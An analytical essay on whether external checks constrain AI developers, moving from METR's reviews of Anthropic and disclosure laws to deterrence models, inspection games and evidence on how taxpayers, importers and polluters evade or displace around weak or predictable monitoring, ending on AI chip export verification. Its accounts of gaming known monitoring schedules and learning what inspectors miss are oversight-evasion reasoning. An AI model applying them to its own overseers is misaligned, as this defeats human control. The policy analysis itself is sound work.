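*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the law would not let an accountant audit a firm on such terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

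Auditors who depend on their clients for fees have been known to go easy on them, but this is a smaller problem in audits of AI companies than in most industries. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. METR does need the companies' permission for its most important work, and even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to be tactful if it expects to return the next year.

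METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic suggests that the reviews have not become a formality. In May it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on that evidence alone. In November it also criticised the next report. But in both cases METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

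Evaluators also disagree about what they should check. Apollo proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that outsiders try to verify or refute them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' current claims are too vague for this, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an advanced model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to behave more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

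The dispute over the claim "not yet twice as fast" supports both sides. The claim was precise enough for METR to check, as Apollo would like. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, so other scientists can't properly judge whether METR's own estimate of about a twofold speedup is right, which is the problem Cotra had in mind.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Companies host embedded evaluators voluntarily, but three sets of rules now require or ask for some disclosure from the largest developers. California's SB 53, one of the three, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes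 the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require an audit, but it protects whistleblowers and lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Enforcement therefore depends largely on someone noticing that a published document is wrong.

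New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles the Californian law and, like it, does not require independent audits. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

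The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, a detailed report on each model and reports of serious incidents. They also agree to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

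The European rules give a public body the power to check a company's statements, while the two American laws mostly require the company to make statements that others can later use against it. Neither approach is based on the assumption that the company is lying. Regular reports should reveal a missing policy or a missed deadline, and they give whistleblowers specific claims to contradict. An undisclosed training run would go undetected unless somebody inside the company spoke up or the Commission knew where to look.

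*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives some idea of what outsiders can learn from published material alone. In it, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly more than half. The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. The average for that commitment was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%.

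The scores measured only what companies disclosed, so those zeros do not prove that 11 companies left their models unprotected. A company might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe, and one with poor security could raise its score by publishing a good description of what it was supposed to be doing.

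## Deterring parties that are undecided

A fine can change what a company does even if nobody ever pays it. A developer tempted to lie in the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires will weigh what it could gain against what it could lose and how likely the state is to find out.

### When a breach stops paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as a choice of this kind. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but more to gain or less to lose.

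Suppose that a breach brings a gain *g* if it stays hidden and a loss *L* if it comes to light, both compared with what the party would have had by complying. A regulator inspects a share *p* of all parties, and an inspection finds an existing breach with probability *d*. The chance of catching any one violator is then *p* × *d*, and the violator expects to make

(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *L*

which is the same as *g* − *pd* × (*g* + *L*). The breach does not pay when this comes to zero or less, that is, when

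*pd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, the product of *p* and *d* must reach 0.1 to deter a breach. A regulator whose inspections find half of all breaches can achieve this by inspecting 20% of parties. If inspections find only one breach in twenty, inspecting everybody gives a product of 0.05, so the regulator would also have to raise the loss to 19.

| Chance that an inspection finds the breach | Share to inspect if the loss is 9 | Share to inspect if the loss is 19 |
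|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | Impossible | 100% |

The same inspections can deter an opportunist but not a determined violator, at least if concealment takes little money or effort, because *d* differs between types of party. Gains differ too. When *pd* is 0.1 and the loss is 9, a party that stands to gain 1 has no reason to cheat. A party that stands to gain 2 does, because *pd* would have to reach 2/11, or about 18%, to deter it. This is why a weak check might deter only 30 of the 40 opportunists in the invented example of 1,000 parties.

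The condition also gives a rough idea of how well fines can deter AI companies. Suppose a false statement is worth $10 million to a company (an invented figure). If California's maximum fine of $1 million were the only loss, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least 10/11, or 91%, to deter the company. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion, so a chance of about 3% would be enough to deter a breach worth the same $10 million. The 91% for California is probably too high, since a company caught lying about catastrophic risk would also lose customers and staff.

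Allingham and Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972, in a model that Sandmo revisits in *An Evasive Topic*. A taxpayer who hides income saves tax at the ordinary rate *t* if the authority doesn't notice. If it does, the taxpayer pays a higher penalty rate *θ* on the hidden amount, and so loses *θ* − *t* per hidden dollar compared with reporting it. Substituting *t* for *g* and *θ* − *t* for *L* gives a threshold of *t*/*θ*. With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, somebody who hides $1,000 either saves $300 or loses $300, so reporting the income is the better choice only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

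Taxpayers can also choose how much to hide. In the model, a higher chance of detection or a higher penalty leads those who still cheat to hide less, so enforcement can help even when it doesn't make people fully honest.

Since the formula includes both the loss and the chance of getting caught, a regulator might prefer to inspect rarely and punish harshly. Becker saw the appeal of this policy, because police, judges and juries cost money, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. He thought this might explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but treated those few severely. One limit, which Becker mentioned, is that judges and juries may refuse to convict. Another is that no company can lose more than it owns. Sandmo adds that inspectors may discover evasion but be unable to prove it in court. If only half of the breaches that inspectors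 find lead to a penalty, the regulator in the first example has to inspect 40% of parties instead of 20%.

People with experience of the courts commonly believe that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who enjoy risk. For those who dislike it, a given percentage increase in the penalty deters more than the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Embezzlers and AI companies may have different attitudes to risk than robbers do.

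### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

So far *p* has been a fixed share of parties, but a violator who can watch the inspectors may be able to choose a safe moment. Arms control analysts began studying this problem in the 1960s with inspection games, mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that could gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of this work.

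Melvin Dresher's 1962 inspection model is one of the earliest. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes it as a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side can count the visits. In the model, an inspection always catches a violation in the same period.

The smallest case has two weeks and one inspection. The violator gains 1 if a violation succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. If the inspector always comes in the same week, the violator acts in the other and gains 1. Choosing the week by coin toss is better, but waiting is still attractive because half the time the inspector uses up the inspection in week one, and the violator can then act in week two without risk.

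The best plan is to inspect in week one with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection for week two. A party that violates the rule in week one then has a 2/3 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/3 chance of losing 1, for an average gain of 1/3. A party that waits has a 1/3 chance of seeing the inspection used in week one, in which case it violates the rule in week two and gains 1. Otherwise it complies and gains nothing, so its average gain is also 1/3. With the coin toss, waiting would have brought an average gain of 1/2.

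Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better still by announcing the odds of an inspection but not its week. Suppose the inspector loses 1 if a violation succeeds and 1/2 if it fails, since even a failed attempt was not deterred. Without an announcement, the two sides have to guess each other's plans. An inspector who felt sure of compliance would rather save the inspection than use it in week one, and the other side knows this. Von Stengel's formulas then give a 7/9 chance that a violation happens at some point. If the inspector instead commits to inspecting in week one with a probability of 1/3, perhaps by spinning a roulette wheel that both sides can examine, the other party complies as long as the inspection is unused. A violation then happens only if the inspection is used in week one, so the chance falls to 1/3.

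The other side must believe that the inspector will follow the wheel's result. At odds of exactly one third, the other side would do equally well by violating the rule at once, so a cautious inspector would choose slightly higher odds. The model also assumes that an inspection never misses a violation in progress. Unpredictable timing prevents a violator from dodging the visit, but it doesn't help an inspector who arrives during a violation and fails to detect it.

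Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies the theory to trains and buses in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so dodging no longer saves money on average once the share of passengers checked reaches the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that share is 5%. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and there would be no fines, so revenue from fines is a poor measure of how well inspections deter fare dodging. Munich was in fact checking about the share that is optimal under the model. Avenhaus suggests that the fines fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time.

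Avenhaus also shows that false alarms weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. In the example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, deterrence requires a 10% chance of catching violators. If an honest party runs a 5% risk of a false accusation, with a loss of 2, the required chance rises to 11%. If that risk is 30%, the required chance is 16%.

### Letters that threaten an audit

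Tax authorities can test deterrence cheaply by writing to some taxpayers and not to others. In the second year of the Danish experiment, Kleven and colleagues found that letters threatening an audit raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This difference suggests that people were responding to the risk of an audit, not just to a reminder to take care over their returns.

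An earlier American experiment, which Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod describe in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, had more mixed results. A random selection of 1,724 Minnesota taxpayers received letters in 1995 saying that the authorities would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Among people with low and middle incomes, those who got the letter increased their tax payments from the previous year more than a control group that got no letter did. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade, and it was not statistically significant among people who had no income from self-employment or farming and did not pay estimated tax in instalments.

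Among high earners, by contrast, reported income fell sharply relative to the control group. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), an earlier version of the study, Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects to negotiate with an auditor has a reason to start from a low figure. Alternatively, the letter may have led wealthy people to consult a tax adviser, who found deductions they had a right to claim. The fall in reported income fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the threat made compliance worse or only made high earners more careful.

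*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combines the results of around 70 trials in which researchers randomly assigned taxpayers to receive different messages or none. About a quarter of taxpayers complied without prompting, and a simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Compared with the reminder alone, an appeal to conscience raised compliance by a further 1.4 points, and a warning about enforcement raised it by a further 3.2.

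A threatening letter raised compliance from about 25% to about 31%, but nearly half of the increase came from the reminder. People who pay after a reminder were probably careless or short of time, so only the 3.2 points added by the threat are good evidence of deterrence. Even that estimate may be too high. In a 2019 version of the analysis, Antinyan and Asatryan found that selective reporting had somewhat inflated the published effects, and that letters worked less well in the long run.

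The modest effect is understandable. A letter can persuade its reader that an audit is likely, which raises *p*, but it does not make the auditor better at finding hidden income. Someone who expects the auditor to find nothing has little reason to worry about an audit.

### What people learn from an audit

An actual audit gives the taxpayer experience of both probabilities. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, followed people in a British programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 tax returns. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for five years afterwards. This change in behaviour accounted for 60–65% of the revenue from the audits, and the money auditors recovered directly made up the rest.

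The increase came entirely from people whose returns contained errors. Some had presumably misunderstood the rules, and the audit corrected them rather than deterred them. Others had learned that auditors could find what they had left out. The effect also lasted longer for more stable sources of income, probably because an audit gives the authority a figure for, say, a pension, and a much lower figure the next year would look odd. In that case, some of the lasting effect comes from a real increase in the chance of detection, and would continue even if taxpayers were no longer afraid.

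In the United States, an audit that found nothing seems to have made later compliance worse. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019) studied about 7,500 self-employed taxpayers. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* estimates that those who had to pay extra tax after an audit reported 64% more taxable income the following year than they would have without one. Those who did not have to pay extra reported about 15% less. Audits still raised reported income by roughly 15% on average across everyone in the study, according to the published version.

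A violator learns something about the check when an inspector fails to find a breach. Suppose a business thinks inspectors are equally likely to find half of all breaches or only one in twenty, so it estimates *d* at 0.275. It puts the probability of an inspection at 40%, and the gain from cheating is again 1 and the loss 9. The product of *p* and *d* is 0.11, which is just enough to deter the business.

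Inspectors now visit the business and overlook an honest mistake, which the business later notices. A miss is more likely if the check is weak (95%) than if it is strong (50%), so the business should raise its estimate of the chance that the check is weak from 50% to about 66%. Its estimate of *d* falls to about 0.21, and the product falls to 0.08. Cheating now looks worthwhile, although nobody at the business had planned to cheat. If the inspectors had found the mistake, the estimate of *d* would have risen to 0.46 and the product to 0.18.

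A business that had made no mistakes would learn nothing about *d* from passing, because there was nothing for the inspectors to find. This fits the British results well. Random audits mostly give clean results to people who really had complied, and those people did not change their behaviour. In the American audits, which were ordinary ones, the tax authority had used risk scores to help choose returns, so the taxpayers who passed probably included more people who had broken the rules without being caught.

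Taxpayers may also draw different conclusions from an audit depending on why they think the authority picked them. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* (2021), a study of Italian tax returns, points out that people who know researchers selected them at random may not take the audit as a sign of how often ordinary audits occur.

The American result also has a more innocent explanation. A cautious taxpayer whose doubtful deduction survives an audit learns that the deduction is acceptable, and may properly claim more of the same next year. The authority also did not choose its targets at random, so audited taxpayers may have differed from the others in ways that the risk scores do not capture.

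Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* avoids the selection problem with a laboratory experiment that varied the share of undeclared income an audit detected. Participants complied more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones, and those who had been relatively compliant before the audit reacted most strongly. They risked only small sums and could not go to prison, so the size of the effect may not carry over outside the laboratory. But the experiment shows that an audit's weakness can itself reduce compliance, without any confusion about deductions.

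How an authority conducts an audit also seems to matter. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared face-to-face audits with postal audits, which are cheaper and increasingly common. Face-to-face audits generally had strong positive effects on later compliance, whereas postal audits sometimes reduced it. This may be because postal audits give taxpayers a fair idea of how little the tax authority can see.

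These findings are a problem for anyone who wants to run a weak check on as many parties as possible. If the American estimates applied elsewhere, and taxpayers in both groups had similar incomes, an audit programme would lower total reported income if fewer than about 19% of its audits led to extra tax (0.19 × 64% ≈ 0.81 × 15%). A regulator could fall below that rate by replacing a few thorough audits with many superficial ones.

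Economists also describe a bomb-crater effect, named after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. Similarly, a taxpayer who has just been audited may feel safe for a few years. This is a belief about *p*, and a tax authority can correct it by sometimes auditing the same person twice in a row. A taxpayer who has learned that audits miss hidden income is harder to deter, and only better audits are likely to help.

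### Mistaken beliefs about the risk

Many people seem to pay the tax they owe, even though Allingham and Sandmo's model implies that almost everybody should cheat. Sandmo notes that realistic estimates of audit rates are well below 10%, far short of the 50% chance of detection that deterred the taxpayer with $1,000 to hide.

Sandmo gives several reasons. Third-party reporting makes detection almost certain for many workers, however rare audits are. Many people would feel guilty about cheating or ashamed if others found out, and both feelings work like an additional penalty. The decision also depends on the risk taxpayers perceive, and some data suggest they greatly overestimate it.

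To the extent that deterrence relies on such overestimates, it takes no extra effort, but a newspaper article revealing that a supposed 30% risk is really 5% could undo it. Relying on overestimates also reverses Maschler's advice about announcements. An inspector gains by publishing the real odds if they are high enough to deter, but otherwise does better to keep quiet. Well-informed parties may notice the silence and guess the reason.

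It is hard to tell how much deterrence depends on people overestimating the risk of being caught. Danish taxpayers who had been audited later reported substantially more income, which Kleven and colleagues take as a sign that the audit raised their estimate of the risk. That would be surprising if most of them had greatly overestimated it beforehand, although an audit is vivid enough that it might worry even people who already thought the risk was high. The letters in Denmark and Minnesota warned people of a high risk or closer scrutiny, so they do not show how people respond to learning that the risk is low. The effect of threatening letters fades over time, which could be because people gradually learn the true audit rate or because they forget the letters. The best evidence that people cheat more when they learn how weak a check is comes from laboratory experiments.

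Most taxpayers see few audits in a lifetime and can stay mistaken about *d* for decades. An AI company with evaluators in its offices sees which questions they ask and what they find, and it knows about any problems they missed. It can also read in Brundage and colleagues' paper what each level of audit cannot detect. The company will soon have a fairly accurate idea of *d*, so a regulator cannot rely on exaggerated fears to deter it and will need better audits or larger penalties.

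## Raising the cost of evasion, and where evasion goes

A company that knows exactly what its auditors miss may still decide against a breach, because hiding one costs money and requires other people to keep quiet. A check can therefore deter some violators it would probably never have caught.

### What concealment is worth

In the earlier example, a violator gained 1 if the breach stayed hidden and lost 9 if it was found. Suppose the regulator inspects everybody and finds half of all breaches. A violator then loses 4 on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9). If concealment cuts the detection probability to 5%, the violator instead gains 0.5 on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9) before subtracting the cost of concealment, so the breach is worthwhile only if that cost is below 0.5.

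Without inspections, the violator would keep the whole gain of 1. If concealment costs 0.4, the violator still breaches but earns only 0.1 on average, so the check removes 90% of the profit while catching one violator in twenty. If concealment costs 0.6, the violator does better by complying.

The sums look very different when the gain is 100.

| Gain if hidden | Loss if discovered | Average result without concealment | Average result with concealment, before paying for it |
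|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 45.5 | 94.55 |
| 100 | 900 | −400 | 50 |

If the penalty stays at 9, the larger breach is profitable even without concealment. If the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, the violator can still profitably spend up to 50 on hiding the breach. Raising the cost of concealment from 0.4 to 0.6 stops the small breach but makes almost no difference to the large one.

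This assumes that a large breach costs no more to hide than a small one. If hiding the large breach cost 100 times as much (60 instead of 0.6), the violator in the last row would comply too. A check is therefore more likely to deter large violations if it covers something that is hard to hide on a large scale, as the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was.

Violators can also switch to a place, time or method that nobody checks. This displacement can cancel the benefit of a check even when the check works well where it applies.

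### Bank deposits and tax treaties

In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) tested that claim in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, using confidential figures on the deposits that each country's residents held in 13 havens between late 2003 and mid-2011.

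The treaties were a weak check because a tax authority could ask only about specific people it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under all its tax treaties between 2006 and 2010. In 2008 a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different one of those clients, the requests would have covered fewer than 5% of them.

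Signing a treaty with a haven reduced the deposits that a country's residents held there by about 11%, compared with deposits that no treaty covered. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not concern. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

But depositors moved little of the money back to their home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but shifted from some havens to others. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%.

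The estimates suggest that displacement cancelled roughly the whole gain. Suppose a haven holds 10% of a country's offshore deposits. A treaty with that haven removes 11% of the deposits held there, or 1.1% of the offshore total. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that such a treaty also raises deposits in each other haven by an average of 1.2%, which adds back about 1.1% of the total (0.9 × 1.2%). The two estimates come from separate regressions, so the close match is partly luck, but it is consistent with total offshore deposits having stayed stable.

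Some evaders may have left their money offshore and started to declare it. The OECD reported that its campaign against offshore evasion brought in almost €14 billion in extra tax from 2009 to 2011. Johannesen and Zucman calculate that this implies about $350 billion of newly disclosed assets, or roughly 6% of what households held in tax havens. They found no sign that the treaties themselves made the owners of Swiss accounts more honest. The share of interest that EU residents declared rose over the period, but no faster in countries that had a treaty with Switzerland.

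### Customs duties and company accounts

A partial check can even leave a government worse off. In 1990 the Philippines required private inspectors to examine imports from nine Asian countries before they left port, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers used the exemption to avoid duty, so the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from the rest of the world, which needed no inspection.

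Shipments worth between $500 and $5,000, which the reform targeted, fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of imports from the nine countries, relative to the comparison group. But the share going to export processing zones, where manufacturers could import materials without duty or inspection, rose by 2.7 points. The combined change was too uncertain to show that duty avoidance had increased, but there was no evidence that it had fallen.

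Yang estimates that the government collected an extra $21.9 million in duties on the small shipments but lost $33.3 million on goods that moved to the zones. After inspection fees, the estimated net loss was $36.8 million over 15 months. Some of the importers may have moved their factories into the zones and used the exemption lawfully, in which case the duties lost on their goods were not evaded.

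The new route probably cost more to set up but less to use. An importer needed a presence or a partner in a zone, but could then bring in goods with little scrutiny. In Yang's model, an importer pays that entry cost only if enough duty is at stake. The data fit this prediction, since products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes shifted more to the new route. The same reasoning explains why a violator with a gain of 100 in the earlier table will pay for concealment that would be unprofitable for a violator with a gain of 1.

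Displacement can also happen within a single tax return. In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies whose reported revenue was lower than the figure from customers, banks and other third parties. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that only 11–19% of the companies in each round filed a corrected return. Some emails never arrived, but most companies simply did not respond.

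When a notice gave the third-party figure, companies that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy. When it gave no figure, they raised it by only 36 cents, presumably because they had to guess how much the authority knew. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents per extra dollar of revenue. A company told of a $100,000 discrepancy would thus add about $93,000 of revenue and $89,000 of costs, leaving less than $4,000 of extra profit to tax.

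Some of those costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues found that some companies had reported costs below the figures their suppliers gave, perhaps because a company that looks small attracts less attention. A company that had hidden both revenue and costs might therefore have had real costs to add. But 28% of the companies that received notices had originally reported no revenue, which careless bookkeeping is unlikely to explain. Only a full audit could distinguish real costs from invented ones, and third-party reporting is supposed to make such audits unnecessary.

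Third-party reporting works better on wages, as in Denmark, than on company profits, because an employee has few other figures to adjust. A company's profit is its revenue minus its costs, so checking only one of them may achieve little if the company can misreport the other.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The United States requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit, but many monitors run only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution around 1,193 of these sites when the monitors were off.

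Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when they had been far below it. It was also absent around sites that measured the air every day.

When the EPA retired a monitor, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that factories had not been moving their dirtiest work to unmonitored days. Zou concludes that polluters briefly cut emissions when the monitors were on, probably with some help from local governments. Cities were about 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day, and these warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy.

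The check therefore reduced pollution slightly, but much less than its readings suggested. If pollution is 1.6% lower on one day in six and unchanged on the other five, the average falls by less than 0.3%, about a sixth of the apparent improvement.

More frequent monitoring might help. Zou found no significant gap around sites that ran every third day. By old EPA estimates, a site cost $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring, so daily monitoring at all of the roughly 600 six-day sites would have cost about $12 million more a year.

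Later official findings about the three-day schedule are less encouraging. Paul Bergstrand, who worked on a review of the monitoring, said in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026) that a 2021 study of the same problem had caught the reviewers' attention. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which reports that review, found that fine particle pollution was about 9% higher when three-day sites were offline. About 36% of intermittent sites had worse air on average when offline, though chance alone would produce some such sites, and the inspectors found no evidence of malice at any particular one.

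The review also found a gap of about 4% at sites that were supposed to run daily. A published schedule cannot explain that gap, but monitors may break down on bad days, or local agencies may switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of monitors seemed to be shut down strategically around pollution alerts.

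The EPA agreed to restrict access to the monitoring schedule. This should make it harder for factories to plan around the monitors, but state and local agencies will still receive the dates because they run the equipment. If local governments coordinate the temporary cuts, as Zou suspects, restricting access will not stop them. The EPA also agreed to compare the monitors regularly with other measurements, which local agencies would find harder to influence.

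### When displacement is still a gain

A check can be worthwhile even if many violators find another route. Suppose that a share *s* of the breaches it stops reappear elsewhere, and that each does *r* times as much harm as before. The check's real benefit is then 1 − *sr* times its apparent benefit. For example, if guards close a road used by smugglers, half of the smugglers might give up while the rest each carry 40% as much over a mountain path. Then *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4, so closing the road delivers 80% of its apparent benefit.

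In the studies of bank treaties and Ecuadorian companies, *sr* was close to 1, so almost nothing remained. In the Philippines it was about 1.5, measured in duties. The mountain path is a better outcome because it costs more to use and carries less. The Philippine zones were expensive to enter, but once inside, an importer could avoid duty more cheaply than before. That importer also has little reason to go back if the government later drops the original check.

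Displacement does further damage when it moves an activity somewhere harder to see. Since 2005 some havens had taxed the interest of European depositors on behalf of their home countries. The rate reached 35%, and the havens passed on three quarters of the proceeds. France, for example, received about 26 cents of each euro of interest its residents earned in Jersey. Johannesen and Zucman found that money moved to escape the new treaties went only to havens outside this arrangement. Some evaders who had paid a little tax anonymously probably ended up paying none.

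Nobody can calculate *sr* from the check's own results. Philippine customs officers who looked only at small shipments would have seen a clear success, as would French officials who looked only at Swiss deposits. Each of these studies had to measure activity that the check did not cover.

### Who keeps evading

Even without displacement, a check changes the mix of violators, which economists call a selection effect. People with little to gain, or nobody to advise them, stop first, so those who remain tend to be richer, better advised and harder to catch.

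Suppose that 90 of 100 evaders hide their income badly and face a 50% chance of detection, while the other 10 hide it well and face a 5% chance. The average chance of detection is 45.5%. If the check persuades 80 of the careless hiders to stop, the average for the remaining 20 evaders is 27.5%. The average falls even though the inspectors are as good as before, so a falling detection rate may be a sign that the check is working.

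Kim and Tajima (2023), in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement*, describe a similar process at borders, where enforcement favours the most skilled smugglers. They argue that walls and patrols can reduce smuggling when staff at official crossings are honest, but only divert the goods if smugglers can bribe those staff.

Evasion among the rich is large enough to distort official estimates of total evasion. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) estimated how much random US audits miss, using evidence from enforcement campaigns that had exposed hidden income. Adding evasion through offshore accounts and businesses whose profits count as their owners' personal income raised the estimate of unreported income among the top 1% by 50% for 2006–2013. An estimate based on random audits alone would therefore have missed about a third of that income.

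An early version of the research, *Tax Evasion by the Wealthy* (2020), reported that random audits "virtually never detect" evasion through offshore banks. On audit data alone, evasion among Americans seemed to rise with income up to the 99th percentile and then drop sharply. Guyton and colleagues' 2023 version limits the finding to the audit methods of 2006–2013, so more specialised audits might detect more.

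Leaked records can reveal evasion that auditors miss. In the 2019 version of *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman matched customer lists from offshore institutions with Scandinavian tax records. They estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about 25% of the tax they owed, whereas random audits found less than 5% at every level of wealth. The leaks came from only a few institutions, so the 25% estimate depends on assumptions about who used other institutions.

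These studies don't prove that tax enforcement drove the smaller evaders out, because rich people have more to hide and offshore banks may not want small customers. But the calculation at the start of this section predicts the same pattern, because a fixed cost of concealment matters less to someone hiding $50 million than to someone hiding $50,000.

### Widening the net

Johannesen and Zucman suggested that havens should sign treaties with every country, which would leave evaders with nowhere to move their money. They also thought that treaties might need to require more than answers to individual requests. If banks reported accounts automatically, a tax authority could learn about them without first suspecting the account holders.

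The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, extends third-party reporting to offshore accounts. Banks in more than 100 countries and territories report foreign customers' accounts to their tax authorities each year, and the authorities pass the information to the customers' home countries.

The results of automatic exchange look much better than those of the 2009 treaties. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that offshore tax evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in under ten years. Households still held wealth worth about 10% of world GDP in tax havens, but by the report's central estimate only about a quarter of it escaped tax. That estimate is uncertain because researchers cannot directly observe how much of this wealth its owners declare. In 2009 evaders had mostly moved their money and kept it secret, whereas under automatic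 exchange many seem to have left it offshore and declared it.

Displacement has not stopped entirely. The exchange covers financial accounts but not houses, and the Observatory warned that some owners had moved money into property. Tax authorities lose from this, but probably less than when money moves from one secretive bank to another, because a house takes longer to buy and sell than a deposit takes to move, and many countries record who owns it.

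## Checking where exported AI chips are

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. But chips are easy to move, and the officials who enforce the restrictions often lose track of them after their first sale abroad. Location verification means any method of confirming where an exported chip is. A smuggler with enough money can probably defeat the current methods, and American legislators are now deciding whether to require location verification anyway.

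### How many chips go missing

The rule does not cut China off completely. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the US decision to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a powerful chip from the American designer Nvidia. Officials call it diversion when somebody moves a chip to a forbidden destination after it was exported to a permitted one.

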